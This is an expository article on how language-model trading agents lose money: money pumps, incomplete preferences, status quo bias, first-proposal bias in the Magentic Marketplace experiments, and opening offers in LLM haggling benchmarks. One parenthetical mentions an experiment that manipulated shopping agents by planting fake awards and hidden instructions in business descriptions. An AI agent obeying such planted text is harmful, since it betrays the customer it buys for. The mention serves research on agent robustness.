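# Exploitability of Language-Model Agents in Simulated Marketplaces and Multi-Turn Trade

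## What it means for a trading agent to be exploited

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model acts over many steps, using tools such as messages, searches and payments. Because these agents can read offers and reply to them, people have begun to let them buy and sell. Researchers occasionally study them in small real marketplaces, but mostly in simulated ones, where software stands in for the shop, the goods and often the other traders. In both settings, researchers have recorded agents taking the first offer that arrives, giving away discounts and agreeing to deals that lose money.

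An agent's principal is the person or firm it trades for. Exploitation here means a loss to the principal that someone on the other side of the trade collects. These losses vary widely in how bad they are and in what would have prevented them. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from economists and philosophers who were thinking about people.

### One small sale

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) had 35 pairs of students bargain over a ticket that the owner could cash in for $3 and the partner for $5. A trader's reservation price is the worst price at which they do at least as well as by not trading, so the owner's was $3 and the partner's was $5. Twenty-nine pairs struck a deal, at an average price of $4.09. A trader's surplus is the gap between their reservation price and the agreed price, so at the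 average price the owner's surplus was $1.09 and the partner's was $0.91. The two surpluses add up to $2 whatever price the pair agrees on, and the price determines how they split it.

Suppose an agent is selling the ticket for the owner, its principal, to a buyer who would pay up to $4.50. If the agent accepts an opening bid of $3.25, the principal is 25 cents better off than with no deal, but $1.25 worse off than if the agent had sold at the buyer's maximum. That $1.25 is called forgone surplus. If the agent accepts $2.50 instead, it has made a losing deal, because the principal would have been better off keeping the ticket.

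An outsider needs only the owner's reservation price to show that a deal was a losing one. Forgone surplus is harder to establish, because it requires showing that the partner would have paid $4.50 in a deal that never happened. Experimenters get around this by assigning the reservation prices themselves, as Kahneman and his co-authors did with the ticket. In a real shop, the partner's reservation price is mostly guesswork.

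### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting holdings or worse, with less money. It is the most serious of the three losses because it has no natural stopping point. It is also the easiest to recognise, because one can compare what the agent held at the start and at the end without knowing what anything was worth.

The textbook example of an exploitable agent has circular preferences: it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and will pay $1 to trade any item for one it prefers.

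| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Reason for accepting | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | prefers C to A | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | prefers B to C | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | prefers A to B | $3 |

After three swaps, the agent holds what it started with but has $3 less, and it has the same reason as before to accept a fourth.

Circular preferences can come from an ordinary habit of judgement. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a professor choosing among three contracts, in which prestige falls as salary rises. The professor prefers the more prestigious of any two neighbouring contracts, because the difference in pay is small, but prefers the highest-paid contract to the most prestigious one, because that difference is large. After paying the dean three bribes of $20 to switch contracts, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

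The professor loses only by treating every offer as the last. Suppose the agent in the table knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the end. It would pay for A if it held B, so accepting the second swap would leave it with A and $3 less. It would rather stop at C, having paid $1, so it makes the first swap and refuses the second. It ends with something it prefers to what it had. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version of the pump, and adds that losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

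He then rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The agent holds A, and the exploiter asks for a dollar to go away. If the agent refuses, it gets one chance to swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, one chance to swap A for C. It would accept C at the last step, and because it foresees this and prefers B to C, it would accept B the step before. Its first choice is therefore in effect between A minus a dollar and B. If its preference for A over B is worth more than a dollar, it pays to keep what it already had, even though the exploiter has hidden nothing from it.

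### Options an agent cannot rank

An agent can also have gaps in its preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

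Gaps in an agent's preferences allow a different money pump. Suppose the agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A-plus) to the egg alone (A), but cannot rank either against the album (B). It starts with A-plus. Someone offers B for it, and the agent may well accept because it cannot rank the two. Someone then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. It now holds A, which it likes less than the A-plus it started with, even though neither trade replaced an item with one it liked less.

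This pump is less reliable than the circular one because the agent's preferences don't require it to accept either swap. If it stops at B, the exploiter has only traded an album for an egg and a dollar. Gustafsson grants that such schemes are an implausible way to make money. But an agent that accepts any trade it has no clear reason to refuse would still fall for this one every time.

### Refusing the first swap

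Turning down the opening swap stops both pumps. An agent that will not give up A for C never starts round the circle, and one that will not give up A-plus for B cannot end with plain A. But the refusal is a different act in the two cases. The agent with circular preferences wants C more than A, so to refuse it has to act against its own preference, out of habit or some attachment to what it already has. The agent with a gap can refuse without acting against anything. (In the go-away-for-a-dollar version, declining the opening demand is not enough; the agent has to go on refusing.)

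*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) generalizes the refusal to trade by modeling an agent as a committee whose members can each veto any change. For example, an agent might keep whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and refuse to swap in either direction. It behaves as if one member cares about pepperoni and another about mushrooms. Wentworth argues that no one can money-pump such an agent, because it accepts only swaps that leave no member worse off.

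Four years later, Wentworth took part of this back in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), which works through a case where the vetoes lead to worse outcomes. Two people share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David have a mushroom pizza. John vetoes a swap to anchovy, which would take him from 2 to 1. David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would take him from 3 to 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they can only get pepperoni by first swapping to anchovy, they keep the mushroom. They have forgone surplus, although nobody has taken anything from them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the pair would do better to sign a contract in advance, in which each gives up a veto with some probability, and that agents with gaps in their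 preferences generally have a reason to fill them in.

A less demanding solution may be Thornley's suggested rule that an agent should never settle for anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent following this rule can swap A-plus for B, but will then refuse plain A because it remembers turning down A-plus. It can also accept anchovy as a step toward pepperoni. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) likewise offers theorems against the claim that agents with incomplete preferences end up with strictly worse outcomes than they could have had.

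Gustafsson would object that what the agent turned down earlier is a sunk cost, and that a rational chooser looks only at the options still open. On that assumption, he builds a longer money pump that forces an agent with gaps in its preferences to pay. Which of them is right about rationality still seems open, but Thornley has the stronger argument about who loses money, because an agent that keeps a record of what it gave up and sticks to the rule does not end up with less than it could have kept. Whether a given agent keeps such a record through a long negotiation has to be measured.

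Plain refusal is attractive because it requires no memory or foresight, but the agent misses every good trade that, when offered, looks like a swap between things it cannot rank. In the ticket sale, where the ranking is clear, an owner who refused every offer would be completely safe from exploitation but would forgo $2 of joint surplus.

### People who keep what they have

People refuse rather often. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in business school. One question asked how to invest an inheritance: shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students were told they had inherited cash. Others were told they had inherited a portfolio already invested mostly in one of the four, which they could change at negligible cost. Of the students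 who inherited cash, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those who inherited mostly municipal bonds and 21% of those who inherited mostly something else.

Only 19 students saw the version with inherited bonds, so that figure is uncertain. The ordering is more reliable, since it held for 17 of the 24 options in the four-way questions. The two economists summarised all their data with two linear equations. If a share *n* of people would choose an option on neutral terms, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* choose it when another option is. For example, an option that 25% of people would pick from a neutral menu is picked by about 38% when it is the status quo and about 21% when it competes with the status quo. This disproportionate tendency to do nothing, or to stick with a current or previous decision, is called status quo bias.

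The word "disproportionate" matters because someone who never switches may simply like what they have. A 1985 study by Neipp and Zeckhauser found that only 3% of Harvard employees changed health plan each year, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser did not count such persistence alone as bias. They compared long-standing staff with newcomers of the same age, who had no existing plan to keep. Their evidence of bias is that, among those aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of long-standing staff were in the old Blue Cross plan, compared with 22.7% of newcomers. They use "inertia" to mean not switching, whatever the reason. From here on, "status quo inertia" means what they call "bias", a tendency to keep the current holding or arrangement beyond what its value justifies. The opposite tendency, accepting a proposed change beyond what its value justifies, is called "over-readiness to trade".

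The closely related endowment effect is people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. Kahneman and colleagues gave coffee mugs to a randomly chosen half of a class of 44 at Cornell, then opened a market. If owning a mug didn't change its value to the students, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

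The students understood how to trade, since in the same session their markets for tokens with a fixed cash value had produced almost exactly the expected number of sales. The reluctance to trade mugs came from the sellers rather than from unusually stingy buyers. In a later experiment, a third group, who owned nothing, chose between a mug and various sums of cash. The median chooser valued the mug at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87 and far below the owners' $7.12.

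The usual explanation for why people hold on to their mugs is loss aversion, meaning that losing something matters more to people than gaining the same thing. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler, 2004) proposes instead that their preferences never change but are incomplete. On that account, people who keep their mugs are doing what Wentworth's committee does, which is consistent with self-interest. It is then hard to call every refusal to trade an error, and some of what looks like a human weakness protects people against the egg-and-album pump.

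The defence may not apply to shopkeeping. Kahneman and colleagues expected that owners would not be reluctant to sell goods they held for resale, and their experiments with tokens confirmed this. A shop's stock is held for resale, so even an agent that had learned human habits from human writing would have no particular reason to be reluctant to sell it.

### Three things "status quo" can mean

So far, the status quo has mostly been something a person holds, such as a mug, a portfolio or a pizza. It can also be a standing arrangement, such as a shop's price list or business plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser include customary company policy among their examples, and Kahneman and colleagues note that people can measure gains and losses from the terms of earlier transactions. In its loosest sense, the term can describe the current offer if accepting it takes less effort than searching further or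 making a counteroffer.

Take an agent that sells a lamp. The lamp cost $6, the list price is $10, and a customer has just offered $8.

| What the agent does | Current holding | Price list | Offer on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $8 | gives it up | departs from it | goes along with it |
| Insists on $10 and makes the sale | gives it up | keeps to it | resists it |
| Insists on $10 and loses the customer | keeps it | keeps to it | resists it |

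Whether the $8 sale shows inertia depends on what counts as the status quo. If it is the price list, the sale shows a lack of inertia, but if it is the standing offer, the agent settled for what was in front of it, which could fairly be called inertia. First-proposal bias, the tendency to choose the first offer more often than its quality explains, is ambiguous in the same way, because the buyer is quick to spend its money and also quick to stop looking. Anyone designing a test to separate inertia from over-readiness to trade has to define the status quo before scoring any sales.

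The readings also differ in what they protect against. Only attachment to the current holding blocks a money pump at the first swap. Attachment to the price list protects the agent from hagglers, but if the supplier raises the cost of the lamp to $11, that attachment keeps the agent charging $10 and losing $1 on every sale.

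## Accepting the first offer in a crowded market

Most of the evidence that agents take the first offer comes from one simulated market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which agents order meals and hire contractors from other agents, with simulated payments and invented businesses. The team, almost all at Microsoft, reported a severe first-proposal bias in every model it tested, giving the business that answered first a "10-30x" advantage. The bias looks real, at least in those models, but it is much less clear that it hurt the buyers, because that depends on what the slower businesses were offering.

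### How an order goes through

An assistant agent buys for a customer, and a service agent sells for a business. At the start, the assistant doesn't know which businesses can fill the order or what they charge, and the service agent doesn't know the customer's budget.

The assistant first sends the market a search query and gets back a list of business names and descriptions. It then writes to some of these businesses, perhaps to ask about parking. A service agent can reply with ordinary text or with an order proposal, a structured offer that lists items, quantities and prices. The assistant accepts a proposal by sending a payment that refers to it. Service agents can't contact a customer first. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, an agent sees new replies only when it fetches them.

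The researchers generated markets of two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. A sample customer, Alice Babel, wants a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. For each customer, the researchers created several businesses with the right items on the menu, drew their prices independently, and gave only some of them the right amenities. A restaurant can therefore look suitable on its menu and turn out to be useless once the assistant asks about the seating. (A separate experiment tested manipulation by planting fake awards and hidden instructions in business descriptions.)

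The score for each purchase is the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Suppose a flautas plate costs $11 on average, so a satisfactory order is worth $22 to Alice. If her assistant pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, her utility is $12. If it pays $9 at a restaurant with music but no outdoor seating, her utility is −$9, which is worse than not ordering.

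Under the formula, Alice loses a dollar of surplus if her assistant overpays by a dollar, but $21 if it saves a dollar and fails to get the seating. The $21 is the difference between the two orders above.

The researchers told each assistant to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. They also gave it the total average price of the desired items, so it could compare a first offer with that figure.

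### More search results, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues measured consumer welfare as the sum of the customers' utilities. The optimum is the total when every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements. They compared agents with this optimum under two kinds of search. In perfect search, the assistant receives the three best-matching businesses. In lexical search, it writes its own queries and pages through lists of ten businesses matched on menu items.

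With perfect search, several models came close to the optimum. Bansal and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the same experiments, lists GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With ordinary search, the proprietary models did worse. They still beat shoppers who ignore amenities and pick either at random or by lowest price among businesses with the right menu, but not a shopper who picks at random among businesses with both the right menu and the right amenities.

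The researchers then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100, and welfare fell for every model they tried. In the larger restaurant market it fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its figure probably understates what the model could do. Microsoft's post gives approximate totals, against an optimum of about 2,200:

| Model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Messages per customer, 100 results |
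|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

(The text of the post puts GPT-5's final total at 1,400, but the chart and the 44% fall both point to about 1,100.)

Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses available, but this does not fully explain the fall in welfare, because Gemini contacted every business it found and still did worse with 100 results than with 3. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists lead agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses. Those conversations would add to the text the model has to keep track of. They would also make early proposals more likely to be poor, and an agent inclined to accept early proposals would then take a poor one. This is a hypothesis, and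 the experiment does not isolate the effect of each part.

Most of Sonnet 4's fall probably came from wrong or missing orders, which is a different problem from taking the first of several good offers. An optimum of 2,200 for 100 customers is $22 each, which under the scoring formula means that a typical order costs around $20 and brings the customer about the same in utility. Sonnet 4 lost about $12 per customer, and overpaying for $20 orders would hardly lose that much in a market where prices scatter around an average. But an order that doesn't fit turns a gain of about $20 into a loss of about $20, so 30 such orders in every 100 would account for the whole fall, as would 60 customers with no order. Microsoft reports that Sonnet 4, when it had many options, frequently contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

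### Fifteen choices per model

Bansal and colleagues tested for two biases that are easy to confuse. One is a preference for businesses at a particular place in the search results. They gave assistants three businesses that were identical except for their place on the list. The frontier models chose each place about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, chose the last one 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

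The other bias concerns which business's proposal arrives first, and here the results were lopsided. Microsoft's post gives these rates:

| Model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Another model, Qwen3-14B, chose none of the three proposals and often failed to complete payments. Across restaurants and contractors, the paper reports that models chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time. The bias was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage that is well below the headline range of 10 to 30.

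The multiple is also a fragile measure for these data. Every rate in the table is a whole number of fifteenths, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices. If so, Sonnet 4.5 bought from the first business 14 times and from the third once. If one purchase had gone to the third business instead of the first, the multiple would have dropped from 14 to 6.5. The multiple is undefined for GPT-4o, which never chose the third proposal.

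The evidence for the preference itself is much stronger. GPT-4.1 took the first of three proposals nine times out of 15, the lowest rate that Bansal and colleagues found. An agent choosing at random would take the first at least that often only about 3% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5's rate, the probability is a few in a million.

The results of the two tests are also compatible. Suppose an assistant writes to all three businesses at once and pays whichever replies first. If the replies arrive in random order, it will spread its purchases evenly over the search results even though nearly all of them go to the first proposal.

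### What the slower businesses were offering

Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents are satisficing, meaning that they stop at the first option that is good enough instead of comparing all of them. They also argue that businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better offers, since agents don't consider even a better proposal if it comes late. This second argument holds only if some of the late proposals were better.

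The paper describes the businesses in the search-position test as identical, but doesn't say whether the proposals in the other test differed in price or fit. Both sets of rates may come from the same runs, grouped once by list position and once by order of arrival. If so, the late proposals were probably nearly identical to the first.

If the proposals were identical, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one, and a shopper with even a slight reason to finish would take it every time. GPT-4o, which took the first proposal 100% of the time, would then have a perfect score, and GPT-4.1's hesitation would have harmed no one.

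It is also unclear what the agents knew when they paid. If an assistant had written to three businesses and found one proposal when it fetched its messages, it had to choose between paying and checking again for replies it could expect but not be sure of. If it found all three proposals together, it had nothing to wait for, and the "first" was just the one at the top of the inbox. Bansal and colleagues say that models with a 100% rate never waited to compare alternatives. However, the rate alone can't show which of these situations occurred, while the times at which each assistant fetched its messages and paid would.

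Waiting seems to have carried no penalty. The utility formula has no term for time or messages sent. Microsoft's *run*, the documentation page for running an experiment, lists a default limit of 100 steps per customer and no penalty for waiting. Unless an assistant was about to run out of steps, checking its messages again would not have reduced Alice's utility. So if later offers had any chance of being better, the agents were wrong not to check for them.

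The welfare results offer a rough check on how much the models lost by accepting the first proposal. Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%, yet Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft put both near the optimum under perfect search. If the models accepted first proposals as often in that condition, then this habit and all their other mistakes together caused only a small loss. The scoring helps explain this, because once search has found three businesses that fit, the agent can lose only the difference between their prices, which is small next to the value of a suitable order.

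The bias could still do harm elsewhere, but the headline claim, an advantage for "response speed over quality", is stronger than the experiment supports. The proposal test shows that faster offers win, but the paper does not report how those offers compared in quality. In a later talk on *Magentic Marketplace*, Gagan Bansal gave the range as "80 to 100%" and also concluded that speed beats quality.

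The paper also describes the pattern as anchoring on the first proposal. Anchoring means that an early number influences later judgements, so the term does not fit an agent that pays at once and makes no later judgement.

### When waiting pays

*BEACON* (2025) sets out economists' classical rule for when a shopper should stop looking, which goes back to Weitzman in 1979. Offers come one at a time from a known range, each costs the same to obtain, and the shopper can always go back to the best so far. The best policy is to stop at the first offer that meets a fixed threshold, set where the expected improvement from one more offer equals the cost of getting it. The threshold depends on how widely offers vary and what another one costs, not on how many the shopper has already seen.

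Suppose prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $20, and each further offer costs $0.20 in time or fees. If a shopper's best offer so far is *p* dollars, the next one has a (*p* − 10)/10 chance of being cheaper, and a cheaper offer saves (*p* − 10)/2 on average. The expected saving from one more offer is therefore (*p* − 10)²/20.

With an offer of $15, the expected saving from getting another is $1.25, far more than the 20 cents it costs, so the shopper should keep looking. At $12 the expected saving is exactly 20 cents, so the shopper should accept any offer of $12 or less. One offer in five is that good, so the shopper looks at five offers on average and spends $1 on getting them. The average price paid is $11, for a total of $12. Someone who always takes the first offer spends $15.20 on average.

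If the shopper loses nothing by waiting and three offers are on their way, it should see all three before choosing. The cheapest averages $12.50 and the first averages $15, so taking the first costs an average of $2.50 more per order.

The shopper who stops at $12 is satisficing too. Accepting a good enough offer is fine if the standard is high enough. At these prices, a shopper who accepted anything up to $16 would take the first offer 60% of the time and would behave as if each further offer cost $1.80. Taking every first offer, even one at $20, would make sense only if another offer cost at least $5.

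Both the $1.80 and the $5 depend on the spread of prices. If prices are spread evenly over a range, accepting any first offer is right when getting another costs at least half the width of the range. If prices run only from $14.80 to $15.20, a cost of 20 cents is enough. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses a market in which a consumer puts firms through a series of checks and the optimal search ends with the first firm that passes them all. Magentic's all-or-nothing test of fit is close to that if suitable businesses charge similar prices.

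A real shopper often doesn't know the range of prices and has to learn it from the quotes. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) adapts the rule to this case. As a shopper grows more confident that the market is cheap, it should hold out for a lower price. Magentic's assistants were better placed because they knew the average price of what they were buying. An assistant offered Alice's flautas plate at $16 could tell at once that the price was bad.

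Researchers could settle whether the agent would have refused a higher price by telling it that three proposals were coming, making the last one cheaper by a known amount, fixing the cost of waiting, and raising the price of the first until the agent refused. If the agent accepted any price below Alice's reservation price of $22, a fast restaurant could double its prices and take nearly all her surplus. If it refused at $12, its preference for first offers would cost her little. Bansal and colleagues do not report such a test.

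### All the options on one page

Waiting is not a factor when an agent sees every option at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a mock shopping page with eight products. In one test the products were identical except that one was cheaper, so choosing any other wasted money. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o missed it 25% of the time. The newer GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. Agents missed a 10% discount far less often.

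The agents did overlook good offers that were visible to them, but mostly when there was little to gain. They made more mistakes when products differed slightly in quality. When one product had a customer rating just 0.1 higher than its otherwise identical rivals, GPT-4o picked a lower-rated one 71.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 15% of the time.

The agents also cared where a product stood on the page. In another experiment the researchers shuffled the products and varied prices, ratings and promotional tags, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Their estimates imply the following choices if all eight products were the same, where an unbiased agent would choose each spot 12.5% of the time:

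| Model | Favourite spot | Chance | Least favoured spot | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | top row, first column | 37% | bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | top row, second column | 27% | bottom row, first column | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | top row, third column | 20% | bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. These preferences are also unstable. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top. Telling agents to ignore position made no significant difference, and strong position effects remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data.

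These results contrast with Magentic's, where GPT-4.1 showed almost no preference for any position in the search results. One likely reason is that a Magentic assistant uses its list to decide whom to write to, and can write to everyone, while the agent on the shopping page has to pick one product directly from the list.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models. It had 28 models book hotels from sets of real New York properties, showing each set in two orders. Five small models chose whichever option came first between 88% and 100% of the time. None of the other 23 did so more than 80.7% of the time, and nearly all of them responded to price, GPT-5.4 most strongly of all. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, which gave more weight to review scores, averaged $393.

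Kireyev presents this screening as a check for Magentic's first-proposal effect, but the screening tests only part of that effect. A model that compares two hotels well when it sees both may still pay for the first if the second offer arrives a minute later. The published first-proposal rates are all for models released in 2025 or earlier, and the hotel results don't show whether their successors are more likely to wait for other offers.

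*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to measuring patience. Its agents trade in a market where buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and an agent can either accept the other side's price or wait for a better one. The models differed considerably in how large a gap between bid and asking price they would accept. With the model the paper calls GPT Small, buyers accepted the seller's price when the gap was about $0.25 on average, while sellers mostly waited for the gap to close. If the same model can be hasty as a buyer and patient as a seller, how often it accepts the first proposal as a buyer may be a poor guide to how it would sell.

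### Collecting offers before choosing

If agents do lose money by paying too early, the obvious remedy is to stop them from paying until the offers are in, which doesn't require a better model. *Magentic Marketplace* could deliver proposals in batches, or the buyer's software could block payments until a deadline. Some experimental markets already work in rounds. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent approached by several others in the same round receives all their messages together.

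*When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026), from the MACH Alliance, an industry group, describes a working prototype. A fictional retailer needs 100 tents and will pay up to $94 each. Its buying agent finds four suppliers, rejects one whose credentials don't check out, and negotiates with the other three simultaneously. It must wait for every supplier's final answer, then take the cheapest acceptable offer. In the standard run, this let the buyer compare final prices of $92.24 from Summit and $91.68 from Cascade. Without the rule, the order would have gone to whichever supplier replied first.

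The rule saved at most 56 cents a tent, or $56 on an order of $9,168, and only if Summit would otherwise have replied first. The MACH Alliance doesn't report runs with and without the rule, so the prototype is better evidence that collecting offers is practical than that it is worth much. The saving should be larger when prices vary more, as in the $10-to-$20 example, where seeing all three offers saves $2.50.

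Waiting for every supplier also lets the slowest one hold up the order. A deadline prevents that, but the buyer may miss a good offer that arrives late. Even with all the offers available, an agent may favour the one at the top of the list, and the results from Allouah and colleagues suggest that telling it not to won't help much. The buyer could shuffle the offers and ask several times. If the acceptable offers differ only in price, it is better to have ordinary code pick the cheapest, so that the model's biases don't affect the choice.

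Collecting every offer can't improve the offers themselves, though. Summit's agent had private instructions allowing it to go as low as $86, but its final offer was $92.24. By waiting for every reply, the buyer got its tents for $91.68, which was $5.68 more than the cheapest supplier would have taken.

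## Opening offers and concessions in two-party haggling

When two language models haggle over price, they nearly always reach a deal, and the deal usually leaves both sides better off. How they split the gain depends heavily on each side's opening offer.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a software framework in which models bargain with each other. GPT-4 was the best negotiator of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and models won substantially more often when they pretended to be desperate or acted aggressively. More recent experiments track individual offers, which shows when in a haggle each side gains or loses money.

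### The range both sides can accept

Suppose a seller paid $400 for a camera and a buyer will pay up to $500. Any price in between leaves both better off and divides the $100 surplus between them. In alternating-offer bargaining, one side names a price and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. Normally neither side knows the other's limit.

A concession is a move from your own last offer towards the other side's. Dollar amounts are hard to compare across goods, so Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, express each offer as the share of the surplus it would give to the side making it. For a seller with cost *c* who asks price *p* of a buyer with limit *v*, the share is

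(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)

If a camera seller will accept as little as $400 and the buyer will pay up to $500, the surplus is $100. An ask of $480 claims 0.8 of that surplus, and lowering it to $450 is a concession of 0.3. An ask of $550 claims 1.5 times the surplus, and the buyer won't pay it because it is above their $500 limit.

The timing of concessions matters as well as their size. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) simulates truck companies that follow fixed concession curves. A cooperative company's total concession grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a hardliner's to the cube of that time, and a deadline exploiter's to the fifth power. Halfway through, they have made 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32 of their total concessions, respectively. A language model left to itself follows no such curve, and its offers are not guaranteed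 to keep moving in one direction.

### One camera, nine steps

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete haggle from its benchmark, AgoraBench, over the camera with the limits given above. The buyer is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the seller is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Step | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks $550 | |
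| 2 | | offers $480 |
| 3 | asks $515 | |
| 4 | | offers $475 |
| 5 | asks $500 | |
| 6 | | offers $450 |
| 7 | refuses, stays at $500 | |
| 8 | | offers $480 |
| 9 | accepts $480 | |

The buyer's offers go down while the seller is coming towards it, which Oh and colleagues call unstable anchoring and consider atypical of people. It is odd, but it probably isn't what cost the buyer money. Between its first offer and the close, the buyer conceded nothing at all, while the seller came down by $70. The seller still took $80 of the $100 surplus, because the buyer's first offer had already given it that much. (The seller made a mistake of its own at step 7. Its private reasoning was that $450 was below cost, when it was $50 above.)

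*TERMS-Bench* (2026) describes a negotiation in which GPT-5.4, as a seller with a limit of 17.8, came down from 55 to 34.9 in small steps and eventually accepted 29.72. The buyer's limit was 29.7, so on those figures the seller got the whole surplus despite its large concessions. (The paper puts the seller's share at about zero, which doesn't fit the limits it gives.) An agent can concede a lot and lose little surplus if it opened far outside the range between the two limits, or lose most of the surplus without conceding anything if it opened too generously.

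### Why a price might follow the opening

Suppose the camera seller opens at $550 instead of $520 and the final price rises. The obvious explanation is anchoring, in which the higher offer raises the buyer's idea of a reasonable price even though it carries no information.

An opening offer often carries information about the seller's cost. If the buyer believes that sellers usually ask 30% more than their cost, an opening of $520 suggests a cost of $400, and an opening of $550 suggests $423. A buyer with a $500 limit who aims halfway between that limit and the seller's cost would aim for $450 in the first case and about $462 in the second. The higher opening raises the buyer's target by about $12 even if the buyer has no bias.

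Alternatively, the two sides may be splitting the difference. In the camera haggle, the seller's $515 is halfway between $550 and $480, and the seller presented it as meeting in the middle. If both sides settle midway between their openings, every extra dollar on the seller's opening adds 50 cents to the price, whatever either thinks the camera is worth.

To isolate anchoring, an experimenter would have to choose the seller's opening offer at random, tell the buyer it is random, and script the seller's later offers so that they don't depend on the opening. A buyer who didn't know the opening was random could sensibly treat it as evidence of the seller's cost.

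AgoraBench's anchoring test falls well short of this. Oh and colleagues set the seller's initial price at $550 or $520, and in a third version had the buyer make the first offer. The average prices were:

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

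The $30 difference in openings raised the price by $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40. Oh and colleagues read this as anchoring. However, $12.50 is almost exactly what the buyer in the cost-plus-30% example would pay, and $14.80 is almost half of $30. The sellers are also language models that know their own list price, so some of the effect may come from sellers holding out for more. Each average covers at most ten haggles over one product, which makes the $5.40 particularly weak evidence. Opening first helped two of the three buyers, but not Gemini 1.5 Flash, and all three models are long out of date.

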